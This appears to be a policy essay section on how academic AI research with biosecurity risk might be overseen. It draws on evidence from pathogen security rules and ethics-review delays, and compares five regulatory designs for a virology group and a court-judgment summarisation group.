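Oversight could make it harder for academics to find and publish faults in commercial models, which is an important check on AI companies. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), some major developers of open-weight models already do not consistently promise to spare good-faith testers from legal action, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. If researchers also needed a committee's permission, a university that relied on a company for money or computing might withhold an embarrassing result. Lawmakers could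 avoid most of this problem by exempting tests of other people's models, since a critic can usually publish a fault without releasing new weights.

Oversight is harder to design for labs with small budgets. A company can spread the cost of a compliance team over many products, while a research group of twelve might lose one member to compliance work for months. A fixed cost per model would therefore favour companies and rich universities, which need the least help.

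Researchers might also take their work to a company or another country. If the virology group's members moved abroad and published the same weights there, the same people could download them, and the review would have achieved nothing. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which is about military uses of AI, warns that national funding conditions are weaker without international coordination. But the same argument applies to companies, and several governments regulate them anyway.

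### What the rules on dangerous pathogens cost

The best measurements of how security rules burden scientists come from American research on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by post. No law prohibited him from having them. Morse (2015), who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, recounts the government's response in *Pathogen Security*. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they shipped or received a select agent. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possessed a select agent and added security checks on staff.

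Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for the effects of these laws in the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, and divided the number of papers by the research funding awarded. They compared the results with those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. The table uses the averages that Morse reports.

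| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers became more expensive too, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. If anthrax and Ebola research would have followed the same trend without the new laws, the laws raised the cost of a paper about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

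Even these lower figures reflect more than the effects of regulation. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The government also greatly increased funding after the attacks. Some of that money may have gone to slower or less productive projects, which would raise the cost per paper even without new rules.

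Anthrax and Ebola research grew in other respects. Dias and colleagues found more papers and more authors after 2002, though authors also left at a higher rate, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but fell for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules mainly restricted access to dangerous material, so it would be odd if they caused this decline. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists from the field.

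Researchers still described burdens. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the virologist Lisa Hensley waited about a month for access to an army laboratory in 1998, while later recruits waited six to nine months. The army's rules were stricter than the law required. Scientists elsewhere had to record the exact volume of a sample when they moved it between containers in the same room. In surveys that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers had spent research money on security upgrades, yet 93% thought these agents should be regulated.

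The benefits are harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules.

A fivefold increase is a poor forecast for AI, because an AI group would not need the guards, walls and cameras that made up part of this cost. The paperwork is more comparable. The government made an avoidable mistake in its 2005 rules by imposing the same controls on every select agent, although some were far more dangerous than others. After complaints from scientists and a 2010 presidential order, officials chose 13 agents for the strictest security.

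### Delays from ethics review

Ethics review burdens medical research mainly by delaying it. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) covers 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. At three campuses, 15% of trials needed three or more additional reviews by other committees, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. Biosafety review was among the additional reviews associated with the longest waits.

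The median review time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third, which Caligiuri and colleagues credit to frequent feedback. Part of the fall is probably due to how they selected trials. They included only trials that a board both received and approved in 2014, which excluded the slowest reviews of trials submitted late in the year.

Dutch ethics committees reviewed studies much faster in an emergency. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* gives a median review time of 10.5 days for 28 COVID-19 studies, compared with 98 days for 443 ordinary studies a year earlier. The committees themselves accounted for 8 of the 10.5 days and 50 of the 98. They could not have given every study such priority, but the difference suggests that ordinary proposals sit unread for much of that time.

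Researchers can also lose time before a board sees anything. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one low-risk study at 14 sites. The local researchers took 45 days on average to submit it, and the boards took 14 days to approve it. Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear rules caused some of the delay.

Experts still disagree about how much harm these boards do. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, argues that patients die because of delays, and cites a "real-time" board that cut its turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. Min-Fu Tsan, responding to an earlier article, had objected that Pearce offered no data showing that boards delay trials. The real-time board is good evidence that boards can cause delay, but it also suggests that better procedures could remove most of it.

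Approval times don't measure all the costs of oversight. *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance*, a survey of British health researchers, received about 75 comments saying that approval processes had changed or deterred research. Some people avoided studies that involved contact with patients. Those with bad experiences were probably more likely to comment, but studies that nobody proposes are also a loss, and they are almost impossible to count.

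Delays of this length would matter in AI. In the earlier example of a winner-take-all race for credit, an 85-day wait just before publication would reduce a group's expected credit by about 21%, and a 10.5-day wait would reduce it by about 3%. A fixed time limit for reviewers would therefore help researchers a lot.

### The cost of an unclear exemption

An exemption can also burden researchers if they can't tell where it ends. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) interprets the Act's main research exemption as covering the use of a system for research, but not its publication. Under that interpretation, researchers who publish their code and models, as AI conferences encourage, might take on a company's duties, such as maintaining a risk-management system for as long as a high-risk system exists. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking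 the rules on high-risk systems and €35 million for prohibited systems.

Wernick and Meding's reading depends on treating free academic releases as commercial activity, which other lawyers could reasonably dispute. They accept that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first, but worry more that university lawyers will hold models back when in doubt. They give no count of models withheld for this reason, but based on experience with EU data protection law, they put the chance that the Act will influence research above 50%. In late 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that researchers need guidelines on the exemptions.

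This uncertainty does little to prevent catastrophes. A researcher who publishes a system for ranking job applicants has reason to worry, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. The virology group probably has less reason to worry, because predicting mutations is not on the list and the group did only a small part of its model's training. Giving the virology group a short, clear duty and the recruitment researcher a clear exemption could hinder science less than the current rules do.

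### Regulating large companies as entities

Regulating only the biggest spenders could limit the burden. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating organisations based on their size, whatever their individual models can do. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general AI.

They give three reasons. Training computation is a poor guide to ability: in 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model was better at coding than many larger ones. A company can also endanger people through its conduct, for example by guarding its algorithms badly or failing to vet its staff. And if discovering a dangerous ability brings developers under the law, they have a reason not to look for one.

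This approach would exempt nearly every university without mentioning universities, and it does not rely on the doubtful idea that academics have purer motives. A university that spent $1 billion a year would have the same duties as a company. New York could then delete its specific exemption for universities with almost no harm to research.

But the argument supports regulating large companies first, not leaving everyone else alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan set aside specialised systems and concede that their law might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. For that case, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". Some of the biological tools that RAND rated most worrying may already be examples.

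Their point about testing applies to universities too. The virology group would have one more reason to skip its misuse test if a bad result brought new duties. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying those duties to the model's subject or training data, which the group knows before it runs any test.

### Two projects under five designs

The virology group can be compared with a more typical project, in which five researchers fine-tune a small open-weight language model to summarise court judgments and then publish its weights. The costs below are assumptions, chosen only to compare the designs:

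- A day of a researcher's time costs $400.
- The virology group's misuse test takes two people five weeks, or $20,000, and an outside expert charges $5,000 to check it.
- Testing the court model for a general list of dangerous abilities takes one person two weeks, or $4,000.
- A one-page statement about risks takes a day, and a form that asks whether a project is on a short list takes ten minutes.

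| Design | What triggers review | Who decides | Court-judgment group | Virology group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for large developers only | High yearly spending on AI | The company, supervised by a regulator | No cost | Missed |
| The same capability-based duties for every developer | Release of any model | The developer, using official limits | $4,000 | Caught if it tests honestly; $25,000 |
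| Review as a grant condition | A grant application | The funder | $400 | Caught only if it needs the grant; about $25,000 |
| University committee with a short list | Work on the list | The committee | Ten minutes | Caught if it reports the project; $25,000 |
| Check before weights are published | A planned release of a listed model | An independent reviewer | Ten minutes | Caught if it waits for the check; $25,000 |

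By the earlier break-even formula, a $25,000 review is worth having if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by more than one in 40,000. Delay and lost research would raise that threshold.

**The same duties for everyone** would be the fairest design in one sense, since an attacker who downloads a model doesn't care who built it. Companies would also have no reason to move training runs to a campus to avoid oversight. But officials would first have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no standard thresholds for biology. The court-judgment group would also spend $4,000 looking for dangers that almost certainly aren't there. Officials could reduce this waste by letting groups that add only harmless data rely on the original developer's tests.

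Requiring review for fewer models would save far more. Giving the full $25,000 review to all of the roughly 1,170 biology-specific models in Epoch AI's survey would cost about $29 million. Using a short list to limit the review to one in twenty of them would reduce the cost to about $1.5 million.

**Grant conditions** cost little and come early enough to change a project. Yet a university may meet them only formally, or resist them as government interference, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes uneven enforcement, and consistent decisions are difficult because dangerous research overlaps with medicine. A funder could improve on the usual practice by withholding the final payment until the group reports its misuse test. That would not affect a group that adapted its model without a grant.

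A university committee could reach such a group if every project had to fill in the ten-minute form. Its list might cover models that predict or design the properties of pathogens and toxins, AI agents that control equipment for work on dangerous organisms, and agents built to break into computers unaided. The biosafety committee could sensibly review the biological items if it recruited someone who could test AI models. It should run its review at the same time as any others, since the California figures suggest that extra reviews add weeks.

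The committee might go easy on a well-funded professor, as university safety officers often have, and its list would miss any danger nobody had foreseen. The law requires officials to review the list of select agents every two years, and a list for AI would need to change more often.

### A check before the weights are published

A review just before release would be the last chance to examine the finished model while it can still be withheld, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts so much weight on the steps before release. But a reviewer who appears only at the end may be asked to reject a year's work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends analysing risks before development begins, because nobody can revise decisions such as the choice of training data after release. A committee at the start and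 a check at the end would therefore work better together than either alone.

The reviewer would need to judge how much risk the model adds beyond that of models anyone can already download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the marginal risk. The marginal risk may often be small, because open models are already strong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The report also warns that many small increases can add up to a large one, so a reviewer should not approve a model merely because the previous one was nearly as dangerous.

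There are options between open release and refusal. The virology group could follow *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) and first offer controlled access, publishing the weights only if no serious harm emerged over a sufficient period. *Beyond the Binary* would keep open access for most systems, but let only credentialed researchers download those that pass a safety threshold. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* also matches access to risk and checks that users are legitimate.

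Controlled access also has drawbacks. Somebody has to run the server and vet the users, possibly for years after the grant ends. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that restricting a model may leave outsiders knowing less about what it can do. The researchers might also get less credit, because many promotion committees have only recently learned to value open-source software and may not value a restricted release at all.

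Enforcement would be difficult because a research group could upload its model without review. Websites that host models could require proof of review before accepting a listed model, and remove any listed model without it. A group could use another site, but most academics want colleagues to find their work, so few would have reason to. The university or funder could penalise groups that still avoided review.

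Some biosecurity researchers want governments to evaluate AI models. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), published in *Science*, argues that voluntary assessments will not be enough, partly because of "academic pressure to publish quickly". It proposes official evaluations before release for models trained on very large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports that the researchers believe this could be done without hampering academic freedom. A rule based only on the amount of data might miss the virology group, whose dataset could be small, but the rule for sensitive data would probably cover it.

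Controlling access to the data would catch the virology group even earlier, because it would have to explain its plans when it applied for the data. It would also make it harder for others to add back the viral data that Evo 2's developers left out. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins argues that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it for anonymous users. Such controls could work for new experimental results, but not for the many sequences already public.

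### Rewarding groups that take care

Oversight would burden researchers less if they did not also lose credit by taking precautions. In the earlier worked example, a group had no reason to rush if the loser of a race kept at least half the credit. Two biology journals already consider papers from scooped teams, and AI conferences could do the same for groups scooped while testing their models for misuse.

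Conferences could also keep groups from losing credit for finishing first while they test a model. The virology group could register its finished model by submitting a short code computed from the file. The code would later prove that the file existed on that date without revealing its contents. The conference would treat the registration date as the date of the result and give the group five more weeks to submit the paper. Its rival could still win users by publishing weights first, but doing so would no longer let it claim to have finished first.

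Funders could help with the remaining cost by paying for the misuse test as a separate item, so that the group would not have to take $25,000 from its research budget. Governments could offer free tests at a national centre, which would also help universities that have no biosecurity specialists. Promotion committees could give credit for a well-run restricted release, as they now do for open-source software.

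The evidence for these reforms is indirect, because the studies of competition for credit measured the quality of research, not its safety. Nobody seems to have tested whether such rewards make researchers take more safety precautions. A conference could test this by offering the five-week extension to a random half of the groups that registered a listed model, then counting how many in each half completed a misuse test before release.
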